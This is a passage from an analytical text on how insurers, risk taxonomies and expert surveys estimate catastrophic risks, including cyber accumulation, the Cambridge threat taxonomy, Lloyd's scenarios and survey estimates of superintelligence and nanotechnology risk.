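The chapter reprints Bostrom's 2013 grid of scope and severity and places a few AI failures on it. An AI failure that disrupts one organization's work is local and endurable. If the organization provides healthcare, patients may die, which raises the severity. An AI that runs a widely used logistics database could spread the disaster worldwide by blocking access to the data or destroying it. At its most powerful, AI could go "all the way into the extreme upper right hand box", where Bostrom puts existential risks. The chapter has no table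 that sorts hazards by whether they are unprecedented or could be global, and it does not mention nanotechnology or simulation shutdown.

Zhou and colleagues class AI under both uncertainty and ignorance. They quote the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that AI catastrophes, unlike asteroid strikes, have no actuarial statistics and, unlike some proposed physics disasters, have no well-confirmed model that could rule them out.

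The grid fits ordinary computer failures less well. Zhou and colleagues describe the cyber counterpart of an existential risk as one that disrupts the global market or civilization and is "terminal to most existing actors". An event that bankrupted most companies would meet that description, but people could recover from it, so Bostrom would not call it existential.

Computers could also contribute to an existential catastrophe by helping to start a nuclear war. The chapter treats Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, as a precedent for a nuclear disaster. It is a weak precedent, because damaging centrifuges is very different from setting off a nuclear weapon.

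### Which losses insurers accept

Drawing on a 2015 study of the London market, Zhou and colleagues divide computer losses into two groups:

| Insurable | Uninsurable, or insurable only with restrictions |
|---|---|
| Breaches of privacy | Damage to reputation |
| Crime and fraud | Interruption of business |
| Liability for failures of network security | Theft of trade secrets, and espionage |
| Damage to software and data | Damage to physical property |
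| Extortion | Death and injury |

Insurers are more willing to cover a loss if someone other than the customer can measure it, as lawyers do after a privacy breach. It also helps if they can insist on precautions such as backups. The losses in the right-hand column are there for various reasons. A trade secret may go from priceless to worthless when a thief publishes it, while death and injury already come under ordinary liability insurance. Business interruption is there because insurers feared accumulation, in which one event stops many of their customers from working.

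They have since become less cautious about interruption. According to Pain (2023) in *Cyber Risk Accumulation*, cyber policies commonly covered it by 2023, though sometimes only up to a fraction of the policy's overall limit. The market has also grown. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate of about 2 billion dollars for 2014, and Uddagiri puts worldwide premiums in 2025 at close to 15 billion in *Introducing Moody's RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0*.

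### The nine conditions of insurability

*Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) uses a more systematic test, nine conditions that Baruch Berliner proposed in 1982. The first five are actuarial, the next two concern the market and the last two society. The table applies them to a data breach at one company, a worldwide outage at a large cloud provider (a company that rents out computing over the internet) and a flawed superintelligence. The verdicts in the table are not Biener and colleagues' own.

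| Condition | Data breach | Worldwide cloud outage | Flawed superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses are independent and their probability is known | Mostly | No, customers lose service together | No |
| The insurer could survive the largest possible loss | Yes | Only if it keeps its limits low | No |
| The average loss is moderate | Yes | For each customer, but not in total | No |
| Losses are frequent enough to average out | Yes | No | No |
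| Neither side knows much more than the other | Doubtful | Doubtful, since the provider knows most | No, the developer knows far more |
| The premium covers the cost and customers can afford it | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Customers find the limits on cover acceptable | Mostly | Often too low | No |
| Cover is consistent with public policy | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, if it encourages developers to take risks |
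| The law allows cover | Mostly, though not for every fine | Yes | Perhaps, but there might be no courts left |

Data breaches pass most of the tests. TechTarget's *What CIOs need to know about cyber risk insurance issues* cites 12,195 confirmed breaches in Verizon's 2025 report and an average cost of $4.44 million per breach in IBM's. Such data used to be much scarcer. Biener and colleagues searched a database of 22,075 operational losses at companies worldwide up to 2009 and found only 994 that involved computers.

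The main remaining difficulty is that a company knows more about its own security than its insurer does. Insurers therefore ask many questions, sometimes more than fifty, according to Help Net Security's *Reading between the lines of a cyber insurance policy* (2026). If an answer turns out to be false, the insurer may refuse to pay.

Moral hazard is less of a problem for a worldwide cloud outage than for a data breach. Insurance can make a company careless about its own passwords, but one customer's carelessness is unlikely to bring down a large cloud provider. The outage is hard to insure mainly because many customers would suffer losses at once and the total could be very large. Insurers can limit the total they would have to pay by lowering coverage limits, though this leaves customers with less protection. Lower limits wouldn't help if a flawed superintelligence harmed nearly everyone,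 because there would no longer be both a working insurer to pay and a customer to receive the money.

### Why computer losses accumulate

Distance does little to prevent companies from suffering computer losses at the same time, because companies in Lagos and Toronto may run the same operating system and rent computers from the same supplier. According to a study by Swiss Re and the London School of Economics, summarized in *Swiss Re: Extreme Cyber Accumulation Is Too Big For Private Capital* (Hinton, 2026), three firms controlled 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024. Three companies process 97% of credit card transactions.

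Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of claiming 1 million dollars. It should expect an average of 100 claims a year, costing 100 million dollars, whether or not the companies share software. But sharing affects how far a single year can depart from the average. If *n* is the number of companies, *p* the chance of a claim and *ρ* the correlation between the claims of any two companies, the standard deviation of the number of claims is

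√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

If the claims are independent, *ρ* is 0 and the standard deviation is about 10 claims, so a year with 150 claims would be extremely unlikely. If *ρ* is only 0.01, the standard deviation is about 100 claims.

Adding customers would barely reduce the insurer's relative risk if claims are correlated. With 100,000 companies, the standard deviation falls to about 3% of the expected number of claims if the companies are independent, but stays close to 100% if the correlation *ρ* is 0.01. If *ρ* is 1, the insurer with 10,000 customers pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and 10 billion dollars in the other.

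The correlation depends on the kind of failure. Pain uses a scheme by Rainer Böhme and Gaurav Kataria, which classifies failures by whether they spread within a company and whether they affect many companies. A hard disk failure does neither. An employee who abuses their access can damage a whole company's network but rarely anyone else's. Deceptive emails can catch people at many companies without disabling all the computers at any of them. Worms and viruses copy themselves, so they can damage whole networks at many companies.

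A company that improves its security also protects the businesses connected to it. Because those businesses pay nothing towards the cost, Zhou and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on security. An insurer can require better security from its own customers, but not from the uninsured businesses they deal with.

Most cyberattacks, even expensive ones, do not accumulate in this way. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped production for five weeks and, by an estimate Uddagiri quotes, cost about 1.9 billion pounds. It hurt many suppliers, all of which served that one company. Mican, in *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk*, warns investors against mistaking prominent attacks for systemic ones.

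### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

NotPetya is the clearest precedent for an attack whose losses accumulate across many companies. In June 2017 the attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It then copied itself through company networks around the world, partly using a technique stolen from the US National Security Agency. Zhou and colleagues had warned that a government's cyber weapon could leak and later be used on unrelated targets.

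The American government estimated the total damage at about 10 billion dollars. Property Claim Services, which compiles figures on insured losses, put the insured part at about 3 billion. Most of the insured loss fell on ordinary property policies, which insurers had written without computer attacks in mind. Insurers call such unintended cover "silent cyber". They don't charge for it because they don't know they are providing it.

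On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by distributing a faulty update, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services, estimated direct losses of 5.4 billion dollars for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. It expected insurers to pay 10% to 20% of this, or roughly 0.5 to 1.1 billion dollars. CyberCube, which models cyber risk, estimated insured losses worldwide at 0.4 to 1.5 billion dollars. Insurers' share of the losses was small partly because many policies cover business interruption only after a waiting period of several hours, and many companies had recovered by then.

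A classification by cause separates these events because one was an attack and the other an accident. For an insurer they were very similar, because in both cases a trusted program distributed a harmful update to many companies. An event's class can also depend on the victim. Biener and colleagues sort cyber risks into the actions of people, failures of technology, failed internal processes and external events. Inadequate testing of an update is a technology failure for CrowdStrike, but the outage was an external event for an airline that used its software, because a supplier had failed.

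Large computer failures have happened before, but one much larger than NotPetya would be unprecedented in scale. NotPetya cost insurers only about 4% as much as Hurricane Katrina. Pain wrote in 2023 that a truly catastrophic cyber incident had yet to occur, and Uddagiri finds no true systemic event in 2025 either. The closest was a software fault at Amazon's cloud business in October, which disrupted thousands of companies for about 15 hours.

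### A weakness in shared cryptography

Companies that use different software may rely on the same few mathematical methods to keep data secret and to prove who sent it. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the official American post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They are withholding the details.

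The NSA described a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, while the White House cyber office and the US cybersecurity agency CISA saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026). Both statements can be true, because a weakness may be serious before many people can exploit it.

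A mathematical weakness of this kind poses a greater accumulation risk than a faulty update because it affects every product that uses the method, whoever made it. A faulty update affects one supplier's customers, so an insurer can limit its losses by choosing companies with different suppliers. Repairs are also slow. The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption* (2026) quotes a government cryptographer as saying that past changes of standard took 10 to 15 years, although 73% of human traffic on Cloudflare's large network already uses post-quantum encryption.

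Moving everyone to the new standards would remove these particular weaknesses, but companies would all still depend on the same mathematics. Anthropic announced on 30 November that an algorithm it developed had lowered its long-term confidence in two major post-quantum standards. The joint statement describes that work as unrelated to the new findings.

Insurers have no obvious way to price the risk of broken encryption. *IBM's Quantum Safety Lead Doesn't Expect A Cyber Catastrophe* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a talk that John Buselli of IBM gave at a cyber risk conference in late October, before the announcement. Buselli did not expect quantum computers to cause an insurance catastrophe, and thought that if one came it would hit payment networks. But he said that nobody had shown him how to price the risk.

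### Exclusions, worst cases and state support

Insurers protect themselves from the largest losses mainly by refusing to cover them. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck claimed about 1.4 billion dollars under its property insurance, and its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, which the policies excluded. Help Net Security reports that a New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in May 2023, and that the parties settled in January 2024. From March 2023, Lloyd's required its insurers to exclude state-backed attacks explicitly from new cyber policies.

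According to Pain, many of the new exclusions apply only if an attack seriously impairs a state's security or ability to function. They also set out how to establish that a state was responsible, which is often difficult. An attack like NotPetya could still lead to a court case, because NotPetya badly disrupted Ukraine while many of the largest insured losses were in other countries. The exclusions would not apply to an accident like the CrowdStrike outage.

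Other exclusions do apply to accidents. Cyber policies commonly exclude failures of public infrastructure, such as the electricity grid and the internet backbone. TechTarget reports that exclusions for systemic supply chain failures are now common too. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) notes that exclusions for damage by AI are still rare in cyber policies.

Insurers also keep their limits low. Pain cites a broker's report that many will pay no more than $5 million on one policy, so a large company has to combine several. Limits let an insurer calculate its worst case, but an insurer with 10,000 such policies could still owe $50 billion if every customer claimed the full amount at once.

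Modelled worst-case losses vary enormously. The loss of 3.5 trillion dollars in the Lloyd's payment-system scenario is more than 230 times the cyber premiums insurers collected in 2025. Most of that loss would be uninsured, so the figure is a poor guide to what insurers would have to pay. Pain reports that in some simulations the insured loss from a rare, industry-wide event is about as large as that from some natural catastrophes, but that the results depend heavily on the assumptions.

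Modellers are still refining their methods. The insurers Beazley and Munich Re and the broker Gallagher Re published a joint model of malware that hits many companies at once in *Triple threat* (2024). Mican writes that Moody's used the Amazon outage of October 2025 to check its cloud model. This check is useful, but a model that correctly predicts the cost of a 15-hour outage may still be badly wrong about one that lasts a fortnight.

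Cyber insurance prices are not rising to reflect the danger. Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*, reports that American insurers' cyber claims rose 20% in 2025, and that by early 2026 rates had fallen for eight quarters in a row. Claims took only about 53% of premiums, so the cover was still profitable. Insurers at Lloyd's made a similar mistake before the 1980s by relying too much on losses from a quiet period.

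Insurers now pass some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose some or all of their value if a specified disaster occurs. The Geneva Association counts at least five insurers and reinsurers that have sold cyber risk to investors since the start of 2023, including through the first full cyber catastrophe bonds. The bonds help only if investors will accept a risk that insurers can't measure well.

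The remaining option is a state backstop, under which the government pays losses above a certain amount. Swiss Re and the London School of Economics argue in their study that the accumulated losses from extreme cyber events exceed what private companies can bear, and recommend sharing them among governments, insurers and investors. Pain argues that taxpayers would probably have to pay for much of a cyber catastrophe anyway, so it is better to agree on the terms beforehand.

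Zhou and colleagues cite a warning that a badly designed government-backed scheme would let insurers keep the profits while taxpayers bore the losses, and would remove the incentive to make products secure. Security analyst Chase Cunningham, quoted by Help Net Security, would support a US federal backstop only as a last resort, for customers who could prove they met minimum security standards. A carefully designed backstop could work for a long cloud outage, but it would be worthless if a superintelligence destroyed both the government and the insurers.

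## The Cambridge taxonomy of threats

An insurer worried about accumulation needs a list of the events that could cause it. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, a research group at the university's business school, drew one up for insurers, international companies and governments. *A Taxonomy of Threats for Macro-Catastrophe Risk Management* (Coburn, Ralph and colleagues, 2013) describes twelve categories, with more than fifty types of threat between them. A threat here is a hazard that could cause social and economic damage on an international scale.

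The Cambridge taxonomy has twelve categories: financial shocks, trade disputes, geopolitical conflict, political violence, natural catastrophes, climatic catastrophes, environmental catastrophes, technological catastrophes, disease outbreaks, humanitarian crises, "externalities" (threats from space) and "other". It sorts threats by cause, partly because threats with very different causes should be roughly independent, which simplifies the statistics. The Cambridge researchers also considered sorting threats by the systems they damage, by how they do harm or by how long the harm lasts.

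### The entry rule

The researchers started from history, covering about 160 years in their first version and going back to the year 1000 in the 2013 version. They read chronologies year by year, picked out the disruptive events, gave each a rough label for its cause and merged the labels into types. They also searched disaster databases and asked roughly 350 contacts for comments.

To qualify, a type of threat must first be frequent enough. Either an event of the type has happened in the past 1,000 years, or one could happen somewhere in the world with a yearly likelihood above 0.1%. The event must also do at least one of these things within a single year:

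- kill more than 1,000 people, or injure or seriously sicken more than 5,000
- substantially interrupt normal life and business for more than a week in a major region or country, or in an international industry
- destroy property that would cost 10 billion dollars to replace, or wipe out a similar value of assets
- cost at least one country 1% of its gross domestic product

These thresholds are low. The Future of Humanity Institute's example of a global catastrophe has 10 million deaths, 10,000 times the Cambridge threshold, and the institute gave 10 billion dollars as a loss too small to count. A hurricane that cost one small island 1% of its output would qualify under the Cambridge thresholds, although they are meant to exclude local disasters.

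The likelihood test matters because even a perfect historical record would miss some qualifying threats. If a threat has a yearly chance of exactly 0.1%, the chance that it occurs at least once in 1,000 years is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

More than a third of such threats would therefore be absent from the record, so anyone estimating their likelihood would have no past cases to use.

Coburn and colleagues' second way of including threats without historical precedent is to count near misses, which they call "counter-factual" events. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, but the United States and the Soviet Union came close during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Chernobyl reactor released 10% of its radioactive inventory in 1986, but American regulators plan for accidents that release up to 60%.

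The Cambridge taxonomy also includes hazards that scientists have proposed, if there is "a legitimate debate and a significant evidence base". Its examples are a sudden collapse of ice shelves, a switch in ocean currents and a lasting change in the jet stream. It includes these as a precaution, without assuming that any of them will happen. The criterion could also admit hazards of a kind that has never occurred, but all three examples have prehistoric precedents, one of which the taxonomy dates to 9000 BC. These precedents are simply too old to fall within the thousand years searched for the taxonomy.

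### Whether catastrophes are ever unprecedented

Coburn and colleagues argue that catastrophes have a limited number of basic causes, and that "it is rare for a catastrophe to be completely unprecedented". In their view, people are surprised mainly because their memories are short. They are arguing against a kind of fatalism that they associate with Nassim Taleb's "Black Swans", extreme events that nobody expects and that seem predictable only afterwards. If all future crises were like that, studying threats in detail would be pointless.

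The Cambridge taxonomy uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. Almost nobody expected an attack of that scale and sophistication, but political violence is centuries old. The taxonomy concedes that listing terrorism as a cause may not cover every form or severity of attack, but argues that a manager who knows terrorism is a type of threat understands the world better than one who ignores it.

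That is true, but it does not help much in predicting the size of the next attack. The same paper uses the 2001 attacks as its example of a "Dragon King", an event of a known class that is far larger than anyone expected. The attacks killed almost 3,000 people, several times as many as any earlier terrorist attack. Someone applying the Cambridge rule in 2000 would have found no single attack that killed 1,000 people, and would have needed other grounds for listing terrorism, such as the thousands hurt by nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

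An analyst needs a record of how large past events were to estimate how large future ones might be. Suppose that attacks killing at least 100 people happen once a year on average, and that the frequency of attacks with at least a given death toll falls as a power of that toll. If the exponent is 1, attacks that kill at least 3,000 happen once in 30 years. If it is 2, they happen once in 900 years. Knowing that terrorism has happened before does not help an analyst choose between these figures, but a long list of attacks and their death tolls might.

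The argument is also weaker for new technology, because every type of catastrophe has a first case. All the dated examples in the technological category are from 1940 or later, although the search went back to the year 1000. Someone using the same method in 1900 would have missed reactor meltdowns and computer viruses.

Superintelligence has a precedent only if the class is very broad. The taxonomy has such a class, "technological accident", in which a new technology has unexpected effects that harm people. The examples are the pesticide DDT, the drug thalidomide and a chemical in babies' bottles. A flawed superintelligence fits the description, but nobody could use thalidomide to estimate how likely such a machine is or how many people it would kill. Coburn and colleagues say that unprecedented catastrophes are rare but not impossible, so superintelligence does not refute their claim, though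 their argument gives no reason to think superintelligence less likely.

### Technology, space and "other"

The appendix to the 2013 paper lists 47 types, slightly fewer than the text promises. These are the entries in the technological category, the one for space and the catch-all:

| Category | Type | Examples given |
|---|---|---|
| Technological catastrophe | Nuclear meltdown | Chernobyl, Fukushima |
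| | Industrial accident | Bhopal |
| | Infrastructure failure | The New York blackout of 2003 |
| | Technological accident | DDT, thalidomide |
| | Cyber-catastrophe | The "I Love You" virus, Stuxnet |
| Externality | Meteorite | The Tunguska explosion of 1908 |
| | Solar storm | The Carrington event of 1859 |
| Other | None | None |

Computer failure is therefore a separate type, covering viruses, hacking and other security problems. NotPetya would clearly belong there. The CrowdStrike outage might instead be an infrastructure failure, since that type includes accidental breakdowns. One of the listed cyber-catastrophes is a $45 million theft, which is less than half a percent of the cost threshold, so the type must have qualified for another reason.

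Neither AI nor nanotechnology appears by name. The researchers had probably heard of both hazards, since Lloyd's had published its nanotechnology report six years earlier and the paper thanks a Lloyd's manager for his help. *Trying to Define the Risk Landscape* (2013), a set of slides the centre presented two months later, mentions "new technology hazards" among the dangers that scientists have proposed but that have no historical precedent. The chart in the slides has grown to 55 types of threat, including satellite failure and ozone layer collapse, but still has no entry for AI or nanotechnology.

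Superintelligence would qualify on likelihood if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were above 0.1%, which compounds to about 10% over a century. It might also qualify as a scientific conjecture. It is the subject of legitimate debate, but it is hard to decide how much evidence is "significant" because the taxonomy does not define the term.

A hazard whose largest events are too rare to pass the likelihood test can still be listed if it has smaller versions. Bostrom puts impacts by bodies at least a kilometre across at one in half a million years, which is 500 times too rare. Meteorites are on the list because of smaller objects, such as the one that could have destroyed a city but exploded over Tunguska, a nearly empty part of Siberia. Superintelligence has no accepted smaller version, unless accidents with today's AI count as events of the same kind.

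Simulation shutdown would easily pass the test of harm, but it has no recorded cases or recognizable near misses, so it would have to qualify on likelihood or as a conjecture. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that we live in a simulation. If simulations last about a century on average, which is within the range Turchin and colleagues suggest, the yearly chance of a shutdown is about 0.33%, three times the threshold. If a simulation instead has a 1% chance of being shut down per century, the yearly figure is about one in 30,000, a thirtieth of the threshold. Nobody has evidence for either assumption, and a purely philosophical debate doesn't meet the requirement for an evidence base, so the rule excludes simulation shutdown.

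### Fifty threats at 1% a year

For each type of threat, the Cambridge taxonomy aims to provide a scenario so severe that something at least as bad has only a 1% chance of happening somewhere in the world each year. This is one point on an exceedance probability curve, and it lets a company compare a pandemic with a trade embargo of similar rarity. The paper cautions that the 1% is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

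With fifty independent threats, the average number of such events is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 a year, or one every two years. The chance of at least one in any given year is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

and the chance of two or more is about 9%.

Coburn and colleagues infer that a company should expect to manage one of these events about every two years. This is too pessimistic, because not every event affects every company. A revised version, *A Taxonomy of Threats for Complex Risk Management* (Coburn, Bowman and colleagues, 2014), mentions a broker's database in which major companies suffer a severe "reversal of fortune" about once every seven years, and not always because of an outside catastrophe.

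The calculation also assumes independence, which the authors' own matrix of triggers contradicts. The matrix has a row for each category as a cause and a column for each as a consequence, with ratings from 0 to 4:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The two threats are unrelated |
| 1 | The first cannot cause the second, but would make its effects worse |
| 2 | The first could contribute to causing the second |
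| 3 | The first could directly trigger the second |
| 4 | The first could trigger another threat in its own category |

Only 4 of the 132 ratings are 0, while 67 are 2 or 3. All ten of the other categories with a row are rated at least 2 for their ability to cause a financial shock. The Cambridge taxonomy describes independence among the twelve categories as a first approximation. But the figure of one event every two years assumes that the fifty types are also independent, even though many of them share a category and so have a rating of 4.

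As with correlated computer claims, dependence leaves the average unchanged but makes events cluster. Suppose the fifty threats come in 25 pairs, and both threats in a pair always strike in the same year. The average is still 0.5 events a year, and the chance of a year with any event falls to 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%. But every such year now has at least two events, so the chance of two or more rises from 9% to 22%. This is worse for an insurer, which can use quiet years to rebuild its capital only if it survives the bad ones. Japan had three types of event from the list in March 2011, when an earthquake caused a tsunami, which caused a nuclear meltdown.

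Some of the ratings look wrong. Technological catastrophes get a 0 for causing environmental ones, although the environmental category includes the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which began with an explosion on a drilling rig. Geopolitical conflict gets only a 1 for causing technological catastrophes and disease outbreaks. Yet at a Cambridge seminar described in Lloyd's *Cassandras and catastronomics*, Coburn asked the audience to imagine a conflict in which one side engineered a cyber catastrophe or a bioterrorist attack, and warned that "these risks could correlate." Perhaps such attacks count as political violence, which gets a 3 for both.

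The "other" category has an empty row, since nobody can say what an unknown threat would cause. But its column contains only 1s, which means that no known threat could trigger an unknown one. Nobody can know this either, since a war, for example, might lead a government to rush a dangerous new technology into use.

### The first scenarios

The centre tried its method on a few threats, including a war between China and Japan. In the computer scenario, someone hides a "logic bomb" in a widely used database program, where it causes random errors that are hard to detect. The centre estimated that this would cost the world economy between 3 and 11 trillion dollars. In the pandemic scenario, a new influenza from Brazil infects 43% of the world's population and kills 19 million people.

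The researchers then estimated how each scenario would affect different kinds of insurance, on a scale from −5 to +5. In the centre's slides, the pandemic scores +5 for health insurance and for cancelled events. Motor insurance has a negative score, as do annuities, which pay people an income until they die. Covid-19 later led to many claims for cancelled events and fewer for car accidents. An underwriter can learn from a scenario which claims are likely to rise or fall, even if the 1% is badly wrong.

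The basis for the 1% varies a great deal between threats. There were several influenza pandemics in the twentieth century, so a severe one every hundred years is a reasonable guess, but there was no comparable record of logic bombs.

A 1% benchmark can also miss the worst hazards completely. A threat with a 0.5% chance each year of killing everyone, and no milder form, would easily pass the entry rule, because 0.5% is five times the required likelihood. But the loss at the 1% point on its curve would be zero, so its 1-in-100-year scenario would be an ordinary year. The Cambridge taxonomy also called for 1-in-1,000-year scenarios, which would include such a threat, but gave them much lower priority.

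### AI in the later versions

The 2014 revision kept the earlier chart's entry rule and 55 types, and grouped the types into five broad classes. Later versions had a different purpose. The centre's *Cambridge Taxonomy of Business Risks* (2019) covers anything that might seriously damage a company, from nuclear war to an ineffective board. It has 175 types in six classes: financial, geopolitical, technology, environmental, social and governance.

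AI first appears in this version, in a family called "disruptive technology" with e-commerce, the gig economy and drones. This grouping suggests that the concern was businesses that fail to adapt, not machines that escape control. Computer failures have a separate family, with types such as contagious malware and cloud outage. Nanotechnology is still missing, and so is the "other" category. The nearest thing to a catch-all is "unknown emergent diseases".

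By 2025 AI was a cause of risks in all six classes. The *Cambridge Taxonomy of Digital Technology Risks* (2025), also from the centre, has 139 types of risk, including mass unemployment, wilder swings in financial markets, wars made easier to start by automated weapons, and accidents in factories where fewer people supervise the machines. But no type covers a superintelligence or an AI system that pursues its own goals, and the report mentions nanotechnology only as a source of new industries.

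The compilers still say they group risks by "causal similarity", but risks with AI as a common cause are now scattered across the classes according to what they affect, such as jobs, markets or food supplies. This helps a company see which department a risk concerns, but is less useful for finding where losses could accumulate, because a single fault in a widely used AI system could cause losses in several classes at once.

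### Lloyd's systemic risk scenarios

Lloyd's and the Cambridge centre later developed a larger set of scenarios. The scenarios cover 107 countries at three levels of severity and estimate lost economic output over five years. Lloyd's announced nine scenarios, but The Insurer described the solar storm scenario, published in March 2025, as the "seventh and final" one.

The seven scenarios are extreme weather that causes food and water shortages, a cyberattack, economic stagnation, a volcanic eruption, geopolitical conflict, a pandemic and a solar storm. The estimated losses include $1.6 trillion for the eruption, $2.4 trillion for the solar storm, $5.2 trillion for stagnation and $13.6 trillion for the pandemic. None is about AI or nanotechnology, and hazards of all seven kinds have happened before. For the solar storm, Lloyd's used both Cambridge routes, citing the Carrington event and a storm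 in 2012 that missed the earth.

The cyber scenario is the attack on a payment system that costs the world economy 3.5 trillion dollars. That figure is an average of three versions, weighted by probability, and Lloyd's (2023) gives the details:

| Version | Return period | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 30 years | 3.32% |
| Severe | 200 years | 0.50% |
| Extreme | 1,000 years | 0.12% |

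The losses range from 2.2 trillion dollars in the mildest version to 16 trillion in the worst. The probabilities add up to 3.94%, and multiplying this by 3.5 trillion dollars gives about 140 billion, which Lloyd's calls the expected loss.

Lloyd's describes these as the probabilities over the next five years, but they look like probabilities for a single year. An event with a return period of 30 years has about a 3.3% chance of happening in any one year and about a 16% chance over five. If the return periods are right, the expected loss over five years is nearly five times the published figure.

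The return periods are hard to check. CIR Magazine describes the imagined attack as unprecedented because it hits several financial firms at once. Lloyd's says only that it based the probabilities on "several risk factors". No loss record would let anyone tell a one-in-200-year attack of this kind from a one-in-1,000-year one.

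## Risk lists scored by expert judgement

When a hazard has no loss record, the probability on a risk list usually comes from asking people. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published probability claims. It found that 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to data or a model.

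### The Oxford survey of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported an informal poll of people attending a conference on the subject in Oxford that July. They asked for each person's best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity. They do not state how many people answered. These were the median estimates:

| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
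|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

The respondents thought a natural pandemic was 1,200 times as likely to kill a million people as to kill everyone. For superintelligence the ratio was only two to one, and the median estimate was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction. They apparently imagined that superintelligence would either kill everyone or cause no disaster, with few outcomes in between. If they were right, there would be few smaller disasters from which to estimate the likelihood of extinction.

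Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". They excluded blank answers, although some respondents may have left a question blank because they thought the chance was zero. They also mention the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. People who had just spent days at a conference on catastrophes were probably prone to it, and they may already have been more worried than most experts before they arrived.

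Beard and colleagues add that medians can't safely be combined. Suppose three experts put the chance that someone builds a superintelligence at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 90%, 50% and 10%. Both medians are 50%, and multiplying them gives a 25% chance of extinction. But multiplying each expert's own two figures gives 9%, 25% and 9%, which have a median of 9%.

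### The twelve risks of 2015

The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, published a list with more ambitious figures. Global Challenges' *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), mainly by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, sorts its hazards into four groups:

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Current | Extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, global pandemic, global system collapse |
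| Exogenic (beyond human control) | Major asteroid impact, supervolcano |
| Emerging | Synthetic biology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence, unknown consequences |
| Global policy | Future bad global governance |

The emerging group therefore contains two of the hazards that are unprecedented in kind and a catch-all. Pamlin and Armstrong searched the academic literature, compared the results with the priorities of leading organisations, and held workshops with risk experts and financiers. They kept only hazards that people could do something about, which excluded nearby gamma-ray bursts and would presumably exclude simulation shutdown too.

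*12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation* gives two probabilities for most risks, usually over 100 years. One is for an "infinite impact", in which all human life ends or civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. The other is for reaching the "infinite threshold", which is damage severe enough to start a chain of events that could end that way. For nanotechnology the estimates are 0.8% for the threshold and 0.01% for the impact, and for unknown consequences they are 5% and 0.1%. For AI both estimates are 0–10%, because most experts assumed that an AI able to cause threshold-level damage could also cause an infinite impact. For a pandemic, by contrast, the threshold is 50,000 times as likely as the impact.

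Pamlin and Armstrong describe these figures as an attempt to assemble existing estimates, many of which were guesses. Their notes cite only the Oxford survey and a blog post with its comments for AI, and only the survey for unknown consequences, although it contains no estimate for unknown hazards. The survey is also one of several sources for nanotechnology, but its median for extinction by nanotechnology weapons is 500 times their figure for an infinite impact. They do not explain how they got from the survey's figure to their own, and Beard and colleagues criticise the lack of a transparent method.

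The report is more useful for showing how little anyone knows about these risks. It rates each one on how well people understand the steps leading to disaster, how much data there is, and whether the estimate is a calculation or a guess. Pamlin and Armstrong call AI the risk "where least is known". Their range of 0–10% for AI is consistent with that, but it is so wide that AI could rank anywhere from first to last on the list.

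### Rankings for investors and executives

The consulting firm Towers Watson (2014), whose clients included insurers and pension funds, listed 30 extreme risks to the world's economy and political order. It classed alien invasion as an environmental risk. The firm said it included alien invasion to scan "the horizon with the broadest possible mind", and expected many organisations to drop it at the next stage. The list also includes a "technological singularity", in which computers become more intelligent than people and threaten human life. Nanotechnology appears only as part of "biotech catastrophe".

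The consultants scored the worst case of each risk in four ways:

- **Likelihood** has four steps, from once in 10 years to once in more than 100 years.
- **Intensity** is endurable, crushing or existential, which they compare to a broken leg, paralysis and death.
- **Scope** can be local or global, or can extend to a few later generations or to all of them.
- **Uncertainty** measures how unsure they were about the likelihood and impact.

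Greater likelihood, intensity and scope raise a risk's rank, but greater uncertainty lowers it, because poorly understood risks are hard to plan for. Underwriters, by contrast, charge more when they are unsure. The likelihood scale also gives the same score to an event expected once in 200 years and one expected once in a million years.

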